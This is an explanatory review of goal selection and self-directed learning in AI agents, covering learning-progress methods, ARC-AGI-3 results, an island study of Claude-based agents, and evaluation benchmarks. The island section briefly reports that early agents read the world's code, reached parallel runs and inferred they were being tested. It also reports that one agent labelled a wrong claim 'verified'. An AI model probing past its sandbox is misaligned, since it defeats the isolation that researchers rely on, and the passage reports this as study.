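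Agents that chose objects by learning progress usually did better than agents that chose at random, but the random choice did surprisingly well. Much of the benefit came from giving each object its own goals. Agents whose goals specified all the objects at once hardly moved the joysticks, probably because many such goals were impossible. In the simulation with sticks, choosing at random worked about as well as using learning progress until Forestier and colleagues added ten distractors, which set back the agents that chose at random but made little difference to those that used learning progress.

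A hand-designed sequence did slightly better in the simulations, so the main benefit of learning progress is that designers don't need to know the right order in advance. The percentages also measure the variety of outcomes, not the agents' control over them. When the researchers asked Minecraft agents to move the cart to particular places, the median success rate was 11 per cent with learning progress and 9 per cent with random choice, a difference that could be due to chance.

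### When there are too many goals to measure

The humanoid had to compare only 15 objects. With 25,000 goals, testing each one 20 times would take 500,000 attempts, as many as Gaven and colleagues' agent made in its entire training. An agent can instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but then it won't notice that learning to grow one plant has also taught it to grow others. Designers can also sort the goals into groups in advance, but this works only if the groups are right, and goals written in ordinary language are hard to group.

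MAGELLAN predicts progress from the wording of the goal. The agent is a small language model, and a second copy of the model learns to estimate the probability C(g) that the agent will achieve goal g. It trains on the goals the agent has recently attempted and whether it succeeded. The system also stores earlier versions of this estimator, so it can calculate

progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

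for any goal, including one the agent has never tried. Training moves similar goals closer together in the model's internal representation, so a success with one plant raises the estimate for other plants too.

In the test world, Little-Zoo, an agent can pick things up, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Each goal is an instruction paired with a starting scene. "Grow lion" is impossible if the scene has no water, because the agent cannot grow plants to feed the lion's prey. Of the 25,000 goals, 20,000 were impossible and only 25 involved carnivores.

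MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached 90 per cent success in every category. For goals it had not trained on, its estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that learned about each goal separately. Its average error was higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

A method with expert groups still learned faster. People had put all the impossible goals into one group, so that method could quickly rule them out, whereas MAGELLAN's random choices were usually impossible goals. The expert groups also had an advantage when the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them. When the replacement came while the agent was learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN did about as well as the expert groups. Little-Zoo suits MAGELLAN because things with related names tend to behave in related ways. On the arm's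 table, "push the can" and "push the glued can" look similar but need very different estimates.

### Turning mastered goals into skills

Choosing the right goal doesn't help much if each new goal takes longer to learn than the last. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning mastered goals into skills, much like the options described earlier. A language model with 7 billion parameters breaks a goal into subgoals, and a network with 2 million parameters acts to achieve them. When they reach the goal together, the small network trains on the whole sequence of actions and gradually learns to achieve the goal without the language model's help. The language model can then use that goal as a single step towards a harder one.

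The system mostly offers the language model skills that are likely to work. An estimator like MAGELLAN's predicts how likely the small network is to succeed at each skill from the current situation, and the system offers the skill with that probability. The probability has a small minimum so that the system sometimes offers new skills too.

Carta and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals and 250,000 steps of training. MAGELLAN chose the goals for every method. The other methods learned faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving. It got as far as making a stone pickaxe, while another method that also combined skills got only as far as placing a table.

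HERAKLES also did better on some new goals. After training only on collecting one piece of wood, it collected four 91 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the next best method. It made a wooden sword, which it had never practised, 40 per cent of the time, though this varied a lot between runs. But it made the wooden pickaxe, which it had practised, only 47 per cent of the time, while a language model that chose single actions made the pickaxe 75 per cent of the time but never made the sword.

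### Practising one goal for the sake of another

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress can undervalue a goal that matters mainly because it makes another one possible. Suppose a blue button works only after the agent has pressed a red one and a green one. Once the agent can press red reliably, it makes no more progress on red, but it still has to press red to practise blue.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) introduced M-GRAIL, which values a goal partly by the future progress it allows on other goals. In *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2022), a Baxter robot used M-GRAIL to learn to press six buttons, some of which depended on others. It learned them much faster than a system that tried to learn each chain of buttons as one long skill and needed 300 rounds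 of eight attempts to reach 90 per cent success.

M-GRAIL has to discover these connections by trial and error. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, ask a language model about them before training begins. It estimates which goals would help with which others, and the agent uses the answers to score each goal, roughly as follows:

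score = progress × (importance + α × value for other goals)

The constant α determines how much a goal's value for other goals counts. Suppose the only goal that matters is collecting 64 pieces of wood, which the agent has never managed. The agent's progress on collecting 32 pieces is 0.2, but that goal has no importance of its own, so it would score 0 without the last term. If collecting 32 has a value of 0.9 for other goals and α is 1, it scores 0.18 and the agent practises it.

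The language model also lists skills that would indicate when a goal has become feasible. If "32 pieces" has a weight of 0.8 and the agent succeeds at it 50 per cent of the time, and "16 pieces" has a weight of 0.2 and a success rate of 90 per cent, the feasibility of 64 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The agent can then start trying for 64 before it has made any measurable progress on it.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 written goals in Craftax. When only one goal counted, the agent reached the dungeon 44 per cent of the time after about 1.5 billion steps, compared with 2 per cent with ordinary learning progress. The figures were 79 and 0 per cent for placing a furnace, and 17 and 0 per cent for collecting 64 pieces of wood. Agents that practised only the target always failed. The test is hard for ordinary learning progress because it had no basis for choosing among the other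 255 goals when only the target counted.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the new method learned a little faster but reached about the same final level. It kept an advantage only with agents that could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another, where its average success was 31.3 per cent against 25.5 per cent. Advice about how goals are related therefore seems most useful when a designer has a particular goal in mind or when the agent can reuse its skills directly.

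In this method the language model only gives advice, and a formula chooses the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that choose their own goals. In its game, a player repeatedly picks one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe. The 175 human players got 40 per cent of their attempts right, and then 64 per cent in a surprise test on all the potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while they could choose the potion but worse in the test, because they tended to repeat a potion they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes.

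These models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. The players also had no outside incentive to learn every recipe, so repeating a solved potion was not a mistake under the rules, though it would be a poor way for an agent to build a repertoire.

### Keeping skills and dropping goals

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) counters networks' tendency to forget old skills by choosing goals according to the absolute change in success, so the agent practises a skill more whether it is getting better or worse at it. If the arm's success at moving its gripper fell from 95 to 80 per cent while the other rates changed as before, the probability of choosing that goal would rise from 0.09 to 0.33. If only improvements counted, it would be 0.07. The paper's simulated arm chose among reaching, pushing, lifting and stacking, and used a tenth of its attempts to test itself on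 them. It coped better with forgetting and with changes to its body than an arm that chose at random.

This works only if the agent notices the decline. If it has 25,000 goals and chooses at random 20 per cent of the time, it will randomly pick any particular goal about once in 125,000 attempts. MAGELLAN can infer a decline from failures at similar goals, but not if the agent has forgotten just one unusual skill.

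Other systems protect skills more directly, but with drawbacks. The humanoid never overwrote its stored movements, so it could not forget them, but Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of fixed movements generalises less well than a single trained network. HERAKLES keeps retraining its small network on old skills, which takes extra computation.

M-GRAIL chose its sequences of buttons by expected progress, so once it had learned everything, it had no reason to press red before blue and could no longer carry out the sequence. Romero and colleagues fixed this in a new version, H-GRAIL, which chooses what to practise by progress but learns the sequences from success at the chosen goal. When they changed which buttons depended on which, H-GRAIL's success fell, it started to make progress again, and it learned the new sequences.

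Deciding when to give up on a goal is harder. A success rate stuck at 10 per cent could mean that the goal is impossible, that the agent needs to learn another skill first, or that it needs more practice. Learning progress is zero in all three cases. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes, as future work, measuring progress after the agent has had some time to adapt to a goal, which could reveal improvement that its first attempt doesn't show.

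An agent can also keep pursuing a goal for too long. The humanoid's interest in moving its own hand stayed high throughout, probably because the hand had so many similar paths to learn. If a goal has enough easy variations, learning progress can stay above zero almost indefinitely.

Goals can also conflict. Putting the can in the bin undoes the goal of having it on the table, and training on one goal can make a shared network worse at another. Pappalardo and colleagues' method leaves out such harmful effects. Most of these experiments also reset the scene between attempts, which hides conflicts between outcomes because a tower built in one attempt is never in the way of the next. A robot arm in a kitchen would have to decide whether a new goal is worth knocking down the tower, and none of these selection rules accounts for that loss.

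### What designers still decide

Designers supply the formula for progress and most of the goals in these systems. Forestier and colleagues gave the humanoid a system that tracked each object, and Carta and colleagues gave HERAKLES its 17 goals and a test of success for each. Designers also set the share of random choices, the period over which the agent measures progress, and the length of each attempt.

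A less obvious decision is how much each goal counts. MAGELLAN's stated objective is the average success over all goals. In Little-Zoo, only 20 per cent of the goals are possible, including the 16 per cent that involve picking things up, so an agent that learned only to pick things up would achieve 80 per cent of the best possible score. Gaven and colleagues instead report the average over four categories, on which the same agent would score 25 per cent. Learning progress gives no reason to prefer either average.

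## Do agents built on language models already do this?

In 2026, agents built on large language models began to find goals that nobody had told them about. The best can work out what counts as winning in an unfamiliar game without instructions and then win, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. Some also find things to do in a simulated world with no task, and get better at them.

This is a problem for the idea that an agent should start with as little as possible, because agents built on language models start with more than any others. A language model has learned concepts such as "wall", "tower" and "score" from an enormous amount of human text before it acts in any environment. Either people can supply an agent's concepts and still leave it to discover rules and goals, or these agents are doing less than they seem to be. The best evidence comes from a set of games called ARC-AGI-3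 and from the island environment where Cloos and colleagues placed their agents.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of hand-made games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to find out what the keys do, which patches of colour belong together and what the goal is. When it meets the hidden winning condition, the next level starts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

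The designers tried to exclude anything a player could have learned elsewhere. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), limits the games to "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for ideas that people seem to have from infancy. The games can use objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and things that act with intent. They cannot use letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation doesn't publish the games' informal names, because a name could give away the goal.

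The score depends on how many moves the agent needs. If a middling human player finishes a level in h moves and the agent finishes it in a moves, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

An agent that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 40 scores about 6 per cent. Each run ends if the agent uses five times as many moves as the person. An agent can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level by playing very efficiently, but this does not make up for levels it never finished. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that clears only the first three levels, using twice as many moves as the person, scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10 per cent.

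A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that an agent won 60 per cent of the games. ARC Prize says that humans score 100 per cent, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all of it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

### From 0.26 to 99.9 per cent

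Leading models scored 0.26 per cent at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives later scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also describes three common failures found across 160 replays. In one of them, a model correctly understood the local effect of a move but formed a wrong idea of how the game worked from it.

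Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and The Decoder reports 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software that passes observations and moves between the game and the model, and it determines how much of the game's history the model receives. OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its models write private reasoning before they choose a move, but the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model still received its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's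 score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The "provider adapter" also preserves its private reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores at four settings for how much it reasons show what a difference this makes:

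| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning improved Astra's performance with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because the standard harness forced Astra to keep working out things it had already understood, and more reasoning partly made up for that.

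François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder quotes him as accepting "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. The score with the adapter is the better guide to whether a model can discover the rules of a new world, because an agent that loses its reasoning after every move has little chance to build on it. But people supply the adapter, which provides a way of learning rather than facts about the games, and Astra's score falls by more than a third without it.

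According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic world model, writing the game's mechanics as logical rules, and made up its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. To give an invented example, an agent might write "R touches G → G gone" and "R at 12,40; 3 G left" instead of listing 4,096 coloured cells. Planning with a description like that is much easier than planning with the whole grid. Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels.

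This shorthand is the closest these agents come to forming their own ontology. Nobody told Astra which cells made up an object or which quantities were worth tracking. But it built the shorthand from ideas it already had, such as object, contact and number, and the designers had built the games from much the same ideas.

Other developers have made this step explicit by having a model write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far, and plan with it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists such systems with scores of 99 and 100 per cent on the public games. Those scores are weak evidence, because the developers could study the games first. In the technical paper's tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

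*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. In the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using an open-source language model and a single graphics card. Its agents test ideas about a game with short sequences of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which they can still read after the earlier conversation is gone. The system does not train the model on the test games.

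### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave their agent, Eko, the concepts of its world but not a goal. The thirteen main copies of Eko ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Their island had a dozen cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire. Every hour, a program restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation, leaving only the agent's files, mainly a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. One reason for the hourly restart was that agents without it became less active after a few hours and tended to fall into idle loops.

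The copies started out identical but spent their time differently. Eight eventually climbed the Spire. One never stepped onto a platform and spent hours using the cubes to draw figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Another laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand. The same agent later checked its record of 50 juggling cycles and found that they had been too short for the cube to have been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

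Some of the activities were experiments. One agent noticed that a cube thrown in the middle of a jump went unusually far, and suggested that the cube inherits the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go less high than a throw from the ground. The agent tried this, and it did. Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which Cloos and colleagues had not known was possible. (A coding assistant had added the rule when it wrote the island's program.)

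The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving each one four goals, with an hour per goal, and comparing them with thirteen copies whose memory files were still blank.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
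| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only four blocks | Similar overall, and every agent managed more than four |

The underlying model was the same in both groups, so any learning had to be in the files. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting specific knowledge from them. The island's twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers, and an agent can make more cubes only by throwing the rock hard. After the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. After they deleted the mid-jump throw from another agent's files, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a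 block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

The files also preserved mistakes. A third agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. The agent that never climbed had written that jumping lifts it by about 2 centimetres, labelled this claim "verified", and warned itself that "Climbing is a dead end". It stayed off the platforms in the later tests too.

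These results are good evidence that the agents learned and that their notes contained what they learned. There is less evidence that choosing their own goals helped them. No comparison group spent thirty hours on tasks set by people, and an agent might have learned about the rock from almost any thirty hours on the island. The researchers also tried the deletions on only three agents, which they had picked for the purpose.

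The five runs without the file describing Eko as curious also had a much shorter system prompt, and their range of activities was not clearly different from that of the other runs. But they still had the templates for the memory files. The knowledge template included instructions to separate verified claims from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, so the agent was given a fair amount of scientific method.

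Changing the model had a larger effect. Five agents that ran on GPT-5.5 and five that ran on Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities, although all of them had the file about curiosity. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time on their files or resting. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored about a fifth as high as Opus 4.7 for playfulness, though the judge was a language model. The habit of finding things to do therefore seems to depend more on the model's training, or on the coding assistant around it, than on a description of its character.

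The researchers also had to isolate the agents. In early runs, some agents read the program that defined the world, or found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from nearby folders that they were part of an experiment.

### An agent that was told to invent tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, a folder of files that it could list, read and write. Its instructions were to be curious and, unlike Eko's, to come up with its own tasks. In each run it had to propose a task, solve it and save a summary for later runs.

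The agent was very good at solving the tasks it set itself, but not at choosing them. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the model's training data. If the agent forgot to record a task, it often proposed the same one again. It explored the folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. When a user suggested more original tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

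Nachkov and colleagues conclude that models trained to solve tasks have probably never learned to generate them. The island agents came up with more varied activities without being asked, which suggests that this had changed by 2026. But they also ran on a much more capable model and had more to discover on an island than in a folder of text files, and either difference could explain the result.

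The island agents also kept to familiar patterns more than it first appears. Basketball, hearts, Orion and Christmas trees all came from human culture, as the leap-year checker did, although what the agents learned about throwing cubes did not.

### What people still supplied

All these agents began with a pretrained model. People supplied other things too, and they differed from one experiment to the next:

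| | ARC-AGI-3 | Island | Folder of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Unlabelled coloured cells | The name, position, shape and colour of every object | Text |
| Actions | Up to seven, without explanation | Six named commands, with reasons for each failure | Reading, writing and listing files; running code |
| Goal | To win, in a way that each game defines | None, but a prompt to continue after every stop | An instruction to propose a task |
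| World | Games made from core knowledge | Things to carry, stack, climb and throw | The agent's own program and other files |

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to find a goal that a designer has hidden. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the agent can tell that it has won a level because the level number changes. Inferring a goal is harder than following instructions, and would be useful in a household robot that has to guess what its owner wants. But the goal is still the designer's, and an agent that pursued its own goal, such as making patterns with the blocks, would score nothing.

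The agents on the island chose what to do, but they hardly had to discover what was there. A name like "Spire" suggests something to climb, and a message such as "PickupFailed:OutOfRange" gives the reason an action failed. ARC-AGI-3 omits this kind of help by design. Neither experiment put an agent in an unlabelled world and let it choose its own goals.

### Does pretraining replace learning from scratch?

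One interpretation of these results is that inherited concepts are the quickest route to self-directed learning. The main evidence is how few moves the agents need. ARC-AGI-3's designers checked that random play did not beat any level after the first, even over a million moves, so an agent that started with random movements would get almost no feedback to learn from. People finish the sixth level of one public game in about 50 moves, and Astra usually needs fewer moves than they do. HERAKLES trained for 250,000 steps. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the games differ and pretraining also takes enormous resources.

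This also fits Zador's point about what animals inherit. An agent that already expects objects to persist can use its first moves to find out which patches are objects.

Results on the older ARC puzzles, which give the solver a few worked examples and require no exploration, suggest that pretraining helps a lot but that systems can solve some puzzles without it. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a small network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves roughly 20 to 34 per cent of the first set and 4 per cent of the harder second set. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the second set's public leaderboard. Frieder's system, which uses a language model about two thousand times as large, reached 87.22 per cent.

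Inherited concepts cannot fully explain the improvement, however, because the models that scored below 1 per cent in March had also learned from vast amounts of human text. Better memory accounts for some of the improvement, and training probably accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Astra had learned from the results of its own attempts before it saw these games.

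Some of that practice may have been on similar games. The technical paper warns that a company could generate millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark and train on them, and argues that this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier ARC sets. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code for those puzzles without being given it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such training but may not remove it.

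Sutton holds the opposing view, that language models imitate people and do not go on learning from their own experience. The second claim has more support than the first. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, and the standard harness keeps its notes only within a single game. On the island, too, everything the agents learned was in text files. The files kept growing, the agents rarely deleted anything, and each session began by loading the whole knowledge file into the model's limited context. That worked for thirty hours, but it could not continue indefinitely unless the agents had a good way to decide what to forget.

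The agent that never climbed is probably Sutton's best example. It could have corrected its mistake by trying a jump and a forward movement together, as the other twelve did, but its notes made it less likely to do the kind of checking that Sutton's verification principle depends on.

The mid-jump throw is evidence against the claim that such agents only imitate. The agents couldn't have read about it, because even the people who built the island didn't know about it. They noticed an odd result, tested an explanation and, hours later, used what they had learned. That seems to count as learning from experience, even though the model's weights didn't change.

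The disagreement is partly about what learning has to change. Notes are enough if an agent only has to behave differently because of what happened to it, but they may not be if it has to acquire representations that it couldn't have put into words beforehand, as a person does when learning to ride a bicycle. Nearly everything worth learning in these experiments could be written as a sentence or a short program, so the experiments favoured agents that learn by writing.

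The island and the ARC-AGI-3 games also favoured agents that start with human concepts. The island was full of things to stack and climb, and the ARC-AGI-3 design rules require every game to fit people's basic ideas about objects, space and intention. In worlds like these, starting from inherited concepts has clearly worked better than starting from nothing. Having read about walls would be less help to an agent that received Pierce and Kuipers' 29 unlabelled sensor readings, though having read their paper might help it somewhat.

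## How can an agent be tested when no task was set?

The island and the ARC-AGI-3 games suited agents that already had human concepts. Any test of an agent that forms its own concepts and goals is also likely to favour somebody's ideas, because the tester has to decide what counts as doing well.

Suppose two robot arms each spend a month alone with a can, a bottle and a bin. The first arm mostly sets itself the goal of moving its gripper to some point above the table, and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The second tries to balance the can on the upturned bin, and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If a tester scores each arm on its own goals, the first arm wins because it chose easier ones. If the tester asks both arms to put the can in the bin, the scores are comparable, but they depend on the tester's choice of task and on concepts of "can" and "in" that the arms may not have formed. The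 test would also give no credit to an arm that had learned a different skill, such as tapping out thirty rhythms on the bottle.

Testing an agent on a task reintroduces the concepts and goals that the designer left out. Scoring it on its own goals instead favours agents that choose easy ones. The most common compromise is to set a task but hide it until the agent has finished exploring.

### Tasks revealed after free exploration

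The simulated kitchen scene in which Cartoni and colleagues tested their arm comes from a competition called REAL, short for Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning. The robot first explores without tasks, and then has to reproduce arrangements of objects that it sees in pictures. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, write the aim of the exploration as finding

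θ* = arg max over θ of E[ R(g) ], with g drawn from τ

Here θ is the adjustable settings of the robot's controller, g is a goal, and R(g) is the total reward the robot earns when a tester asks for that goal. The distribution τ covers every goal possible in the environment. Baldassarre and colleagues call the average score an objective measure of what the robot has learned, because the test goals represent everything a user might ask for.

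That condition is hard to meet because someone has to decide how often each kind of goal appears in the test. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 competition, which had 75 subscribers and six finalists, as very hard. The competition's three categories of goals were objects flat on the table, arrangements that also used a shelf, and fully three-dimensional arrangements. On AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* leaderboard, two teams' entries each scored 0.352, 0.330 and 0.021 in these categories and 0.235 overall, the plain average of the three. In their later experiments, Cartoni and colleagues used 25, 15 and 10 goals of the three kinds. Averaging over that mixture would raise the same entries to about 0.28, and neither weighting is more objective than the other.

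An average score can also hide what an agent can do. In Cartoni and colleagues' experiments, the agent with the ready-made sweeping motion scored higher than the agent that controlled its own joints. But the sweeping motion only went along the table, so it was no use for the 25 goals that involved the shelf. The agent with joint control had a wider range, because it found movements that pushed objects off the shelf, although it never learned to put one there.

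In REAL, unlike in many tests, nobody puts the objects back after each attempt during exploration. The arm keeps facing arrangements it has not seen before, which makes it harder for the arm to build on what it has learned.

The hidden tasks also revealed a weakness that the agent's own records might not have shown. The agent carried out 15,000 actions while exploring, but most of its eventual performance came from the first 2,000, and its score was levelling off by about 8,000. Cartoni and colleagues concluded that it needed different actions rather than more.

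However, the designers, unlike the robot, know that the tests will involve moving objects around a table, and can design its learning to suit, for example with the filter that deleted everything that stayed still. Baldassarre and colleagues also point out that a simple laboratory offers so little to learn that a robot's skills will probably match what people later ask for. In a real home, the robot could spend all its free time on a small part of what is there. A good score at a table with one object is therefore weak evidence that free exploration would prepare a robot for a household.

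### A short course in each task

REAL asks the robot to reproduce a picture, which suits an agent that can aim for a goal. An agent that has only learned some useful ways of moving needs a different test. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, measure how quickly an agent learns a task after practising without one. (URLB stands for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark.)

The benchmark has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent controls one of them for up to two million steps, with only an intrinsic reward. It then receives the reward for one of that body's four tasks, such as walking, flipping or reaching to the top left, and has 100,000 steps to learn it. An agent scores 100 per cent if it does as well as an ordinary agent that trained on the task for two million steps.

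Laskin and colleagues compared eight kinds of intrinsic reward with the same learning algorithm. The best methods scored between 40 and 70 per cent. Practising for longer in the free phase often didn't help, and scores stayed level or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons. Methods that learn distinguishable skills, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than methods that seek prediction error or varied observations.

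The most useful part of the design is a comparison with agents that skipped the free phase and started the 100,000 steps with a random network. If an agent scores 60 per cent after exploring and 55 without exploration, exploration accounts for only 5 points. When the agents received exact coordinates and joint angles, those that had not explored did about as well as most of those that had. With camera images, the agents that had not explored did worse, which suggests that much of the benefit of exploration came from learning to interpret the images. The island study's comparison with copies whose memory was blank served the same purpose.

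An agent may score low on this test either because it learned nothing useful or because the 100,000 steps of training failed to use what it had learned. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the latter happens with some skill-learning methods, since an agent with a hundred skills first has to find out which one earns the new reward. They also tried a range of settings for each method and kept those that performed best, so the tests may have influenced the design of agents that were supposed to learn without a task.

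Scores improved quickly, and *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal performance with camera images. It also reports that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, did not transfer easily to new tasks when trained on intrinsic rewards. So an agent can score close to 100 per cent even though part of what it learned on its own is hard to reuse. The twelve tasks are also all things that people like to see robots do, so the benchmark gives no credit for other skills, such as a walker spinning on its head.

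### Counting what the agent can bring about

A tester can avoid choosing tasks by counting how many different outcomes an agent produces. Forestier and colleagues used this measure for most of their results, and it clearly separated agents that explored by pursuing goals from agents that moved at random. But the tester still has to decide which outcomes count as different.

Suppose the tester divides the table into 16 squares and records which of eight directions the can's label faces. One arm has learned to slide the can without turning it and has moved it to 12 squares, with the label always facing forwards. Another has learned to turn the can on the spot and has produced all eight directions in each of 3 squares.

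| What the tester records | Possible outcomes | Sliding arm | Turning arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 16 | 12 (75%) | 3 (19%) |
| Direction of the label | 8 | 1 (13%) | 8 (100%) |
| Both together | 128 | 12 (9%) | 24 (19%) |

The sliding arm is four times as good as the other arm if only position counts, but half as good if position and direction both count. Testers can therefore rank the same two arms differently: one who cares only about where the cans are will prefer the sliding arm, while one who wants to read the labels will prefer the other. Recording everything the sensors detect doesn't solve this, because every flicker of light would then count as a new outcome. Laskin and colleagues decided against scoring agents by the diversity of their data, partly because it is hard to find a general way to measure diversity.

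Some researchers use entropy instead of a count, so that outcomes the agent rarely produces, such as accidents, add little. An arm that leaves the can in each of four squares equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it leaves the can in one square 97 per cent of the time and in each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits, though the count is still four. Entropy does not correct for the choice of squares.

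Neither measure shows that the agent can repeat an outcome on purpose. Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft agents, for example, moved the cart to many places but could rarely move it where the researchers asked.

Cartoni and colleagues gave their agent a network that predicted which actions would change the scene. In one run, 4,269 actions moved an object by more than a centimetre, compared with 2,435 without the network, but the score on the hidden tasks rose only from 0.222 to 0.234. Judging the agents by how much they affected the world would therefore have exaggerated the improvement.

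### Looking for signs of learning in behaviour

In *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Georgeon and Sakellariou reject performance scores altogether. They argue that if nobody gave the agent a goal, testers should look for general qualities in its behavior, as a psychologist might with an infant.

The agent's basic units are interactions, such as "try to move forward and succeed" or "try to move forward and bump", rather than separate observations and actions. The designer sets an inborn value for each interaction. The agent has no information about what any interaction means, but it stores sequences that have occurred and values each one at the sum of its interactions' values. It then tries to carry out sequences with high values.

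In one experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with walls. It could move forward, turn left or right, or touch the square ahead or to either side, and it got back a single bit after each attempt. These were the values:

| Interaction | Value |
|---|---|
| Move forward | 10 |
| Bump into a wall | −10 |
| Turn towards an empty square | 0 |
| Turn towards a wall | −5 |
| Touch a wall | 0 |
| Touch an empty square | −1 |

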